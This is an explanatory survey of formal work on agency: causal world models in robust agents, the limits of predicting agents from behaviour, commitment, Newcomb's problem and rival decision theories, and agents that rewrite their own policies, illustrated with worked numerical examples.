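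Ignorance doesn't always remove an ability. A distracted driver who can't tell whether there is an obstacle can still ensure that there is no collision, because braking works either way. But the driver can't ensure that they brake only when there is an obstacle.

Memory can make up for missing information. If the safe allowed unlimited attempts, the thief could enter every code from 000 to 999, and this strategy would work for any code. But the thief would have to remember which codes had failed. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) defines strategies for agents without memory, who do the same thing every time they reach a given state. If the safe looked the same after each failure, such an agent would enter the same wrong code forever.

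But memory also makes abilities harder to verify. According to *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018), no algorithm can decide in general what groups of agents with imperfect information and perfect memory can ensure. The same paper proves that the problem becomes decidable in a logic where the agents' actions use up a limited resource.

### Why robust agents need causal models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent performs well however its surroundings change, its policies must contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its utility.

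The setting is a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. The decision does not affect the environment, as when a forecaster predicts the weather, and the best policy depends on how likely different events are. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent what changed, and the agent must respond without further practice.

The changes are "local" interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. For example, an intervention may set the variable to a constant, add a fixed amount to it, or switch true to false. A change may also be a mixture, in which one local intervention happens with probability p and another with probability 1 − p.

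An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. Suppose its regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. Then, for almost all environments of this kind, its policies determine an approximate causal model of all the variables upstream of its utility, including the graph and the probabilities. The model is exact when δ is zero, and its errors are at most proportional to δ when δ is small.

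The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a caretaker going down to a cellar must choose between boots and shoes. The caretaker gets 1 for wearing boots on a wet floor or shoes on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. The cellar has a leaky pump, and the floor is wet 80 percent of the time when the pump is on and 30 percent when it is off.

An analyst who knows none of this tells the caretaker that someone will turn on the pump with probability p and will otherwise dry the floor. The floor will then be wet with probability 0.8p, so the best choice changes from shoes to boots when 0.8p passes 1/2, at p = 0.625. The analyst sees only that the caretaker's choice changes at this value of p, and can calculate from it that the probability of a wet floor with the pump on is 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

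Similar mixtures show that this probability is 0.3 with the pump off and 0.55 if nobody touches the pump. Since 0.8 and 0.3 differ, the graph must have an arrow from the pump to the floor. Since 0.55 is halfway between them, the pump normally runs half the time, and the analyst has now recovered the whole model from the person's choices of footwear.

If the caretaker's regret can be as high as 0.05, a switch at p = 0.625 shows only that the probability is between 0.76 and 0.84. An arrow that changed the probability by much less than 0.08 might go undetected. The words "almost all" exclude environments where a variable has no effect on expected utility, for instance because it changes only how much utility varies around its average.

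*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the intuition. To keep its utility high through every disturbance, an agent must take account of the utility's direct causes, the causes of those causes, and so on.

### What an agent without the model cannot do

The contrapositive of the theorem is that an agent can't keep its regret at or below δ under every mixture of local interventions if its policies don't determine an approximately correct causal model.

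Suppose the caretaker has often seen the cellar but has never seen anyone touch the pump. The floor is wet more often when the pump is on, but this could be because the pump leaks or because it starts automatically when the floor is wet. Now someone switches the pump off and tells the caretaker. If the pump leaks, the floor is wet with probability 0.3 and shoes are better. If the pump responds to water, switching it off leaves the probability at 0.55 and boots are better.

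Wearing boots loses 0.4 in expectation if the pump leaks, and wearing shoes loses 0.1 if it responds to water. The best compromise is to choose at random, with a 20 percent chance of boots, which loses 0.08 either way. No policy can keep the caretaker's regret below 0.08 in both cases, and more observations of an untouched pump wouldn't help.

The contrapositive doesn't identify which intervention would make the agent fail, or show that this intervention is likely to occur. This caretaker does well as long as nobody touches the pump. In this result, an agent has "learned a model" if someone could calculate the model from the agent's policies, so the agent doesn't have to store anything resembling a causal graph.

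Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to find policies with low regret. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that adapt when they know that the effects of their actions have changed. Richens and Everitt's two results show that such a system needs an approximately correct causal model to adapt well, and that this model gives it enough information to do so.

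The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most of the agents discussed so far. Ceriscioli and Mohan remove it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), and prove that agents must still learn a causal model when their actions change their surroundings, as a factory robot's do. The requirement that agents be robust to such a wide range of changes is a more serious limitation, because few real agents meet it. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer changes to reveal only part of the model.

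### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal of depth n or less with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

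The agent's policy then determines an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose a robot's wheels slip, so it moves forward on only 75 percent of attempts. If its failure rate is 10 percent, the error is at most 0.065 for goals of depth 101, and 0.0065 for goals of depth 10,001.

The proof relies on either-or goals. For example, the robot must either press a left button and then move forward at most k times in 100 attempts, or press a right button and then move forward more than k times. A competent robot presses the right button when k is low and the left button when k is high. An observer can work out how often the robot's wheels slip from the value of k at which it switches, here about 75.

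This result requires an agent that plans ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, nobody can recover any information from it about the size of these probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, and many different sets of probabilities make the same action most likely.

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided their failure rate is below 1/2. The limit is 1/2 because a robot that tossed a coin to choose a button would achieve either-or goals at least half as often as the best robot, even if it knew nothing about how often its wheels slip.

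*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires agents to do well only on average across goals, and treats each either-or goal as a bet. If the two options succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that loses at most 5 percent of the achievable success rate can choose the worse option at most 5.6 percent of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always chooses the worse option loses less than 4 percent, which is within the limit, so its choice doesn't show which option is better.

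Nayebi also identifies three limits on what any agent's competence can reveal:

- **Hidden states.** If an agent sees only part of the environment, different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour. Low regret then shows that the agent remembers what it needs for its predictions, but does not determine the hidden process. Cifuentes does extend the original theorem to partly hidden environments, but Nayebi points out that this extension uses goals that are themselves fully observed.
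- **Untested distinctions.** No theorem of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes between situations if the difference never matters to its goals.
- **Counterfactuals.** Even a perfect agent may know the effects of interventions without knowing what would have happened in a particular case.

To illustrate the last limit, suppose half of all patients would recover if they took a medicine, and half would recover if they didn't. The same patients might recover either way, or the medicine might cure everyone who would have stayed ill and stop everyone else from recovering. The recovery rates are the same in both cases, so the best policy is too. An agent can therefore choose the best policy without being able to tell whether its treatment was a but-for cause of a patient's recovery.

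An optimal policy for one goal also contains much less information about the environment than optimal policies for many goals do. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that such a policy contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 200 bits, while a full model of the same environment has 39,600 independent probabilities.

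### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

The analyst in the cellar could test the caretaker's response to any intervention, but someone deciding whether to use an AI system in a new setting has usually seen it in only a few others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what such an observer can predict.

The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility. These observations vary enough for the observer to work out the probability of each outcome under each decision. The observer also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the observed environment. Bellot and colleagues call an agent with such a model "grounded".

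In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed population, 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure. The AI will now treat patients who all take another drug that gives them good blood pressure.

| Treatment | Recovery with good blood pressure | Recovery without it | Possible recovery rate if everyone has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All | One-third | 40% to 100% |
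| B | Half | One-third | 20% to 80% |

The last column contains ranges because the data don't show how the other 60 percent of patients would respond if the drug improved their blood pressure. Those patients may differ from the first group in other ways, such as general fitness. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the data exactly. In one, A cures 80 percent of the new patients and B cures 20 percent. In the other, A cures 40 percent and B cures 80 percent. The AI could have learned either model, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

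An observer can rule out a decision only if its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. Let Y = 1 mean that the patient recovers. If the agent has no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision d* under the intervention do(Z = z) if and only if, for some other decision d,

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) > P_d*(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d*(Z ≠ z),

where the subscript shows which decision the agent takes. If 90 percent of the observed patients had good blood pressure and the recovery rates within each group were the same, A would cure at least 90 percent of the new patients and B at most 45 + 10 = 55 percent. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose B. With these recovery rates, this is possible whenever more than two-thirds of the observed patients have good blood pressure. Prediction is therefore easier when the new situation was already common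 in the old environment.

Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the ranges. But if the observer and the agent know only that blood pressures will differ, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is.

Some of the agent's beliefs remain hidden even in the observed environment. Suppose an observer wants to know whether the AI believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another social group. No patient belongs to both groups, so the data can neither confirm nor rule out that the AI believes this.

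Bellot and colleagues also give limits on how much harm an agent thinks it does. Harm here is how often a patient would have recovered only under the alternative treatment. Their printed formula must be wrong, because it gives a harm of 1, the maximum possible, when every patient would recover under either treatment. The correct limits follow from the overall recovery rates, 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B. Going by those rates alone, the AI might believe that choosing A harms anywhere from 0 to 40 percent of patients.

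All of these predictions depend on knowing the agent's goal. Suppose the AI defines recovery differently from the observer, but its definition includes at least 90 percent of the cases that the observer counts as recoveries. In the worst case, the AI then believes that A is 64 percentage points worse than B, instead of 40. If the observer knows nothing about how the two definitions are related, they can't rule out anything from the AI's behaviour. Programs like the one that ran past the CoinRun coin show that an AI's goal can differ from the one an observer assumes.

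### Acting on a wrong model

A wrong causal model can lead an agent to produce effects it didn't foresee. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives the example of a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. The governor expects people to hunt snakes, but they also breed them to collect the bounty, and some of the bred snakes escape.

Let B be the bounty, H hunting and R breeding, each 0 or 1, and let S be the snake population, from 0 to 2. In the true model, H = B, R = B and S = 1 − H + 2R. The governor's model leaves out breeding, so S = 1 − H. In both models the governor's utility is −2S − B × H, where the last term is the cost of paying the hunters.

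| | Snakes expected | Utility expected | Actual snakes | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |

The governor predicted the effect of a policy without allowing for how people would respond to it, which is the mistake Lucas criticised in economists. The true model is still an ordinary structural causal model, because its equations for H and R already include people's responses to the bounty.

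Halpern and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities over causal models. The agent normally updates these with Bayes' rule, which can never raise a probability from zero. In the example, the governor gave the true model a probability of zero, so Halpern and colleagues also specify what the agent would believe after seeing something that all its current models rule out. After such an observation, the governor adopts the true model and repeals the bounty.

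This describes how the governor's beliefs change, but not how the governor comes up with breeding as an explanation, because the analyst supplies the replacement model in advance. The example also makes recovery look too easy. Its equations don't carry snakes over from one period to the next, so the extra snakes disappear as soon as the governor repeals the bounty.

An agent can keep a false model because it never sees evidence against it. In another example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that otherwise the sun won't rise. The sun rises every day, as the tribe's model predicts. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the agent's beliefs make an action seem best and the results of that action give the agent no reason to change those beliefs. Skipping the ritual once would reveal the mistake, but the tribe expects a utility of 9 from performing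 it and 0 from skipping it.

If the same context occurs every time, chance plays no part, and the agent's beliefs allow for the true model, at least as a fallback, its behaviour eventually settles into a steady state. When chance is involved, it may never settle. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, and is sure that one wins 75 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both win 50 percent of the time. If the agent keeps pulling the right-hand lever, it eventually comes to think the left-hand one is probably better and switches, and then the same happens with the left-hand lever. No single result is impossible under either model, so the agent never abandons both and keeps switching forever.

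Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects its models are incomplete. It can't describe what it is missing, but it assigns each action a probability of producing a surprise, and a value to being surprised. Suppose the tribe values each day at 90 percent of the day before. Performing the ritual forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, and skipping it once is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 if nothing surprising happens. If the tribe values a surprise at 100, it should skip the ritual only if it thinks the chance of a surprise exceeds 9/19, or about 47 percent.

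## Policies that have effects apart from the acts they select

An agent's power can depend on what others know about it, as well as on what it knows. Kenton and colleagues describe a two-player game in which A's act affects only B's utility, while B's act affects A's. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. B gets 1 for matching A, and 0 otherwise. A gets 1 if B chooses 1, and 0 otherwise.

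No directed path runs from A's act to A's utility, so by the no-path criterion the act can't affect it. If B expects A to play 0, B plays 0. A can secretly play 1 instead, but B's choice stays the same and A still gets nothing.

A can influence the outcome through its decision rule if B learns that rule before choosing its own, though A seems powerless if B can't respond to the rule. If A's rule is "play 1", B does best by playing 1, and A gets 1. If A's rule is "play 0", B plays 0, and A gets nothing. In a mechanised graph, this influence runs from A's rule to B's rule, then to B's act, and then to A's utility, without passing through A's act.

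This is easier to see when A's rule is random. If A plays 1 with probability 0.6, B still does best by always playing 1. A then gets 1 every time, including the 40 percent of the time when A plays 0.

### An agent the discovery algorithms miss

This game violates the first assumption of the theorem about discovering agents, which is that directed paths link each agent's decisions to its utilities. Kenton and colleagues show that their algorithms label A's act and A's utility as chance variables, so they identify only B as an agent.

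Two other assumptions rule out an A that uses its rule to influence B. Under the second, each agent chooses a best response to the others' rules, and under the third, a fixed ranking settles ties. For any given rule of B's, all of A's rules earn A the same utility, so they tie. A therefore adopts the rule it ranks first, even if that rule is "play 0" and B will respond by playing 0.

If A picks "play 1" because of how B will respond, it breaks the third assumption. If A's payoff changed so that it wanted B to play 0, A would switch rules, even though the two rules would still tie. If playing 1 also slightly reduced A's payoff, A would break the second assumption too, because playing 0 would then be better for any given rule of B's.

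Dropping these assumptions wouldn't be enough to find A. The algorithms test whether A's rule responds to a change in A's payoff while holding every other mechanism fixed, including B's rule. With B's rule fixed, A has no reason to prefer one rule to another, so an experimenter would have to let B respond. Kenton and colleagues leave open how to extend their method to such cases and which agents learn to use this kind of influence.

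### Commitment

People use this kind of influence whenever they commit themselves to a policy so that others will respond to it. Mishra and colleagues model a commitment as an intervention on a decision rule, which is one of their primitive interventions. In their example, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
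|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader by 1 whatever the follower does. A follower who expects top plays left, so the leader gets 2 in the only equilibrium.

If the leader commits to bottom and the follower knows it, the follower plays right. The leader then gets 3 and the follower gets 2, so both do better than before. If the follower doesn't know, the follower still plays left and the leader gets only 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 for this case, but their payoffs imply 1.) Changing the act by itself therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and the follower's response to the policy raises it by 2.

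The leader can do better still by committing to a random policy. If the leader plays top half the time, the follower expects 0.5 from left and 1 from right, so the follower plays right and the leader averages 3.5. Half the time the leader performs the same act as in the original equilibrium, but now gets 4 for it instead of 2. The best commitment is to play top two-thirds of the time. The follower is then indifferent between left and right, and if the follower plays right, the leader averages about 3.67.

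These commitments have to be binding. Once the follower has played right, a leader who promised bottom can get 4 instead of 3 by playing top. A follower who foresees this will ignore the promise and play left. The leader needs something like an enforceable contract, or a program that the follower can read and the leader can't change.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a predictor responds to an agent's policy even though the agent never announced it. The agent can take both a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, or take only the opaque box. The predictor, who is right 99 percent of the time, has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

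*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the problem with the same kind of graph as the game between A and B. The act and the prediction both affect the agent's winnings, but neither affects the other. The agent's decision rule selects the act and also affects the prediction.

An intervention on the act leaves the prediction alone. If the opaque box is full with probability p, the expected winnings are:

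- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of p. An intervention on the decision rule also changes the prediction, which gives a different result:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

By the second calculation, taking one box is better even with a much less accurate predictor, as long as it is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

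The two calculations are compatible because they predict the results of different experiments. MacDermott and colleagues describe how to run both. If experimenters randomly assign acts in a way the predictor can't foresee, the people told to take both boxes will be $1,000 richer on average than those told to take one. If experimenters instead randomly assign decision rules before the predictor makes its prediction, the people given the one-box rule will be $979,000 richer on average. People who accept both results can still disagree about which experiment matches what an agent standing in front of the boxes can do.

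### Evidence and influence

Evidential decision theory gives a third calculation, in which the agent judges an act by what it should expect on learning that it had performed that act, without any intervention. Taking one box is evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so the comparison is again between $990,000 and $11,000, and the theory recommends one box.

The smoking lesion problem shows that this reasoning differs from intervening on a policy. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 percent of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1 percent chance of the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, smokers average $11,000 and non-smokers $990,000, the same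 averages as in Newcomb's problem.

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends not smoking. But the lesion affects the agent's policy, not the other way around, so intervening on either the act or the policy leaves the risk of cancer unchanged, and smoking is worth $1,000 more. Intervening on a policy changes only what depends on the policy, so not every correlation with the policy counts as power over an outcome.

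*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* discusses Meek and Glymour's suggestion that evidential and causal decision theorists agree about rational choice and disagree only about whether to treat the agent's act as an intervention. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, warns that treating the act as an intervention may not be enough to justify causal reasoning, because the agent may have evidence about something downstream of its choice. For instance, suppose a trustworthy source tells an agent facing Newcomb's problem that it will leave with either $1,000 or $1,000,000. Then taking one box implies that the opaque box is full, and taking both implies that it is empty, even if the act is an intervention.

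### Does an agent's power include the effects of its policy?

The argument that it does, applied to Newcomb's problem, has three premises:

1. An agent has power over an outcome if something the agent controls makes a difference to it.
2. An agent controls which policy it follows, as well as which act it performs.
3. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy makes a difference to whether the opaque box is full.

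The agent therefore has power over whether the box is full. If a rational agent should consider everything it has power over, it should take one box.

The third premise is stipulated in Newcomb's problem, and the first is hard to reject. The second is doubtful because the predictor filled the box in response to the policy the agent had yesterday, and resolving today to take one box doesn't change what the predictor found. The graph doesn't show this difficulty because it has a single undated variable for the agent's decision rule.

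Causal decision theory rejects the second premise as it applies here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the theory treats the dependence of outcomes on options as causal, not merely evidential. A causal theorist can accept that policies have effects of their own, but counts those effects as within the agent's power only if some available act would bring about the policy.

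Suppose that, before the predictor makes its prediction, the agent can sign a binding contract to take one box. Signing is an act with a causal path through the decision rule and the prediction to the agent's winnings. An agent who would otherwise take both boxes should pay up to $979,000 for the contract before the prediction, but up to $1,000 to avoid it afterward. If no act was available before the prediction, the agent could do nothing to get the million into the box.

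This reply also applies to the game between A and B. If A can publish its rule, the variable for that act has a path to A's utility, and the no-path criterion again gives the right answer. If A can't publish its rule, the rule still affects B, but A can't use that effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it is also rational to act as if one had committed to it. They report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, reject this and accept that a rational agent may want to bind itself to an act that will later be irrational. On this view, Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Almost any method of choosing, including picking the option that comes first alphabetically, will do well in some problem.

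Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it, so the problem doesn't single out rational agents for punishment. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that being a predictable one-boxer is advantageous, which causal theorists already accept. The LessWrong post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* replies that decision theory is about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are desirable. Another contributor objects that this reply wins the argument by definition.

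### When intervening on acts overstates power

The causal theorist is right about what the agent can still change in Newcomb's problem, but interventions on acts can make an agent seem to have powers it lacks. In a story that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt, Death tells a man in Damascus that it is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Fleeing costs him the equivalent of $1,000, and surviving is worth $1,000,000. Death predicts perfectly where he will be and waits for him there.

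If the man dies after staying or fleeing, an intervention on his act that holds Death's location fixed implies that he would have survived by doing the other. That is a correct but-for judgment about what happened. But telling him before he chooses that he can survive would be badly misleading, because Death will be waiting whichever policy he follows.

Now someone offers to sell him, for $1, a coin whose result even Death can't predict. If he tossed it to decide where to go, he would have a 50 percent chance of surviving. A causal theorist who treats Death's location as independent of the man's choice calculates that going to one of the two cities gives at least as good a chance of survival as tossing the coin, and so refuses to pay. Intervening on the policy gives the sensible answer that he should buy the coin, because he can't survive without it.

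### Intervening on the output of a decision procedure

Functional decision theory offers a way around the problem of timing. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed it, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented it in a philosophy journal. Under this theory, a decision is the output of a mathematical function, and the agent should choose the output that would have the best results. The agent computes the function today, and an accurate predictor computed it yesterday by modeling the agent, much as two calculators can both add 6,288 and 1,048. The sum is the same on either calculator and on any day. Likewise, imagining that the agent's function has a different output means imagining that the predictor got that output too.

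MacDermott and colleagues show that one-boxing doesn't require this idea, because an agent can also reach it by evaluating interventions on its decision rule using ordinary physical causation. They call this updateless causal decision theory. It differs from functional decision theory in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program. Suppose each copy gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other copy gets nothing. Under updateless causal decision theory, an agent evaluates a physical change to its own policy, which doesn't affect the other copy, so defecting is better by $1,000. Under functional decision theory, it evaluates a change to the output of their shared function, which changes both copies, so cooperating is better by $999,000.

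| What the calculation does | Newcomb's problem | With transparent boxes | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the act (evidential) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on the act (causal) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Intervenes on the physical decision rule (updateless causal) | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervenes on the procedure's output (functional) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

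In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see whether the million is there. The predictor has put it there if it predicted that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the $1,000. The prediction has to be about the agent's rule, because an agent with the rule "take one box only if the million is missing" would falsify any simple prediction of its act.

An agent that leaves the $1,000 behind only when it sees the million earns $990,010 on average, while one that always takes both earns $11,000. But an agent that already sees the million gains an extra $1,000 by taking both. To follow the more profitable rule, it must evaluate rules as if it hadn't yet looked, so MacDermott and colleagues call theories that evaluate rules this way "updateless".

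Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose program will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000, and who runs it only after predicting payment. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09 percent of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing. This is hard to accept because it applies even to a victim who already has the blackmail letter and will lose the million by refusing. A causal decision theorist would sign a binding commitment to refuse before any letter arrived, but without one would pay after receiving it.

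### What would it mean for the procedure to give another output?

Interventions on a procedure's output have no agreed definition. A function can't give a different output for the same input, so asking what would happen if it did is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they can't define such interventions in general. Their formula instead takes as given a graph showing what depends on the function's output, and they say that discovering such graphs is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

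Suppose the two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma aren't quite identical, and the second reaches the same answers by a different method. The claim that the first has the power to bring about mutual cooperation then depends on whether both programs count as computing the same function. No experiment that physically changes the first program would settle this, because the second would run as before.

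Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theory has a similar problem. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, so a causal theorist who considers its alternatives is also imagining something impossible. But the causal case is less difficult, because experimenters can assign different acts or decision rules to similar agents and observe the results, which gives claims about those interventions a testable meaning. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, nobody can yet say how a functional decision theorist could learn the effects of a logical intervention, even in principle.

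They suggest conditioning on the decision rule as a practical substitute. This requires only observations of how agents with different rules fare, and it agrees with functional decision theory in all three problems in the table. But it may also count mere correlations, as in the smoking lesion problem. It can identify the rule an agent should be glad to have, but it can't show whether adopting that rule would cause the good results associated with it.

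## Agents that can rewrite their own policies

A leader who promises to follow a policy needs some way to make the promise binding. An agent that can edit its own code could do this alone, by deleting any code that would let it change its mind. Agents can also change their policies by accident. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. In both cases, an agent's action changes the policy that will select its later actions.

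Self-modification of this kind is the basis of an argument against causal models of agents:

1. A causal model predicts the effect of an act by changing one equation and leaving the others as they were.
2. When an agent modifies itself, its act changes the equation that selects its later acts.
3. So once the agent has acted, the model behind the prediction no longer describes it.

The warned driver stopped relying on the disconnected obstacle detector because the car had changed. A mechanised causal graph can represent this policy change with an arrow from one mechanism variable to another. Self-modification is harder to represent because it would need an arrow from an action to a mechanism variable.

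### Why mechanised graphs leave out self-modification

By definition, mechanised graphs have no arrows from object-level variables to mechanism variables. If the algorithm that Kenton and colleagues use to draw these graphs finds such an arrow, it stops and reports an error.

Returning an error is better than returning a wrong graph, but the same kind of arrow is also needed to represent ordinary learning. For example, a gambler who plays the same slot machines twice adjusts to the first payout. Kenton and colleagues include this dependence in an appendix graph that their own algorithm would reject. They then remove it by leaving out the first round's events and merging each first-round mechanism with its counterpart in the second.

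The simplified graph still shows how the gambler would respond to different odds, but it can't show the gambler changing their own policy because it leaves out the first-round act. Merging the two policies would also turn any arrow from the earlier one to the later one into a loop from a variable to itself, which Kenton and colleagues do not permit.

### Giving the policy a date

The main reply to the argument is to "unroll" the agent in time, with separate variables for its policy before and after each act. Let Pₜ be the policy the agent has stored at time t, Oₜ what it observes, and Aₜ its act:

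Aₜ = Pₜ(Oₜ)

Pₜ₊₁ = G(Pₜ, Aₜ)

The first equation makes the agent do whatever its stored policy prescribes. In the second, the update rule G determines how the act changes that policy. The policy is therefore an ordinary variable, like the position of a switch, and rewriting it is an ordinary effect of an act. Neither equation changes when the agent modifies itself, so the third step of the argument fails.

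Everitt and colleagues model an agent that can rewrite its own policy. Each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world and the name of the policy it will use next. The agent keeps its current policy by naming it. The names could be the texts of computer programs, which an interpreter turns into policies.

The model has to refer to policies by name because no agent can have every policy available to it. A policy specifies which policy to adopt after each possible history. If an agent could adopt any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible, so some policies must lack names.

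Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification. The standard Q-learning algorithm, for example, estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience. Its choice in a given situation changes as it learns, but only because its history has grown, so it follows the same policy from histories to actions throughout.

An agent that rewrites itself also follows a fixed rule from histories to actions, which is to do whatever its currently stored program prescribes. The rule is fixed because the starting program and the history determine which program is stored. Every self-modifying agent in the model therefore behaves exactly like some agent with a fixed policy. The two differ only if someone intervenes on the stored program, which changes what the self-modifying agent does and has no equivalent in the fixed-policy agent.

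Compagno and Zennaro object that models with a time dimension hard-code the agent's policy, which makes them too inflexible to represent different actions on the same system. This criticism is fair for models that give the agent one fixed rule throughout, but it doesn't apply to an unrolled model with a variable for the stored policy. Such a model hard-codes only the update rule, and an analyst can set the variable to any available policy.

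### A mouse that can stop planning

Suppose the mouse on the ice now acts twice. At the first step, it can keep its planner, which computes the better direction, or replace it with the rule "always go right". At the second step, it learns the odds and uses its stored policy to pick a direction.

Let R be 1 if the mouse replaces its planner and 0 if it doesn't. Let Q be the probability that the cheese is on the right at the second step, which is either 0.9 or 0.1. The other equations are:

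- P₂ = "always go right" if R = 1, and the planner if R = 0
- D = right if P₂ is "always go right" or Q = 0.9, and left otherwise

| Stored policy at the second step | Chance of cheese if Q = 0.9 | Chance of cheese if Q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.70 (goes right) | 0.70 (goes left) |
| "Always go right" | 0.70 (goes right) | 0.30 (goes right) |

Before the first step, the mouse can secure a 0.70 chance of cheese wherever the cheese is likely to be. It can't do this after replacing its planner, even though the ice and the cheese haven't changed. An ordinary intervention in the unrolled model predicts this, since do(R = 1) changes P₂, which affects D. If the odds switch to 0.1, replacing the planner is also a but-for cause of the lower chance.

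A claim about what a self-modifying agent can do must therefore specify a time and a stored policy. Intervening only on the later act can hide the ability the agent has lost. After the mouse has replaced its planner, nothing in it would make it go left, but when Q = 0.1, do(D = left) still gives it a 0.70 chance of cheese because its legs still work.

A concurrent game structure can represent the loss if each state records the stored policy. At the second step, the mouse has two moves if it kept its planner and one if it didn't. The coalition operator then gives the right answer in each state.

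A sensible mouse may still give up its planner. Suppose planning is as bad for the mouse as losing a 0.05 chance of cheese, and the odds will switch from 0.9 to 0.1 with probability s. Keeping the planner has an expected value of 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, and replacing it has an expected value of 0.70 − 0.40s, so replacement is better if s is below 0.125. Losing an ability can also benefit an agent when others respond to the loss, as when a leader gains by committing to a policy.

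Under the adaptation definition, replacing the planner with a fixed rule even stops the mouse from being an agent, because the rule never adapts. But the mouse and its earlier self together still count as an agent, as do a thermostat and its designer.

### Rewriting the update rule

Unrolling assumes that the update rule stays fixed, but some agents could rewrite that rule too. The "Gödel machine", a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, can rewrite any part of its own code, including the code that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

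It is better to let Pₜ stand for the agent's whole program, including any code that edits the program, than to give the update rule its own variable. That variable would need its own update rule, which would raise the same problem again. If Pₜ is the whole program, the only mechanism that must stay fixed is the one that runs the stored program. If the agent can also alter its processor, Pₜ has to include the state of the hardware, and the fixed mechanism is physics.

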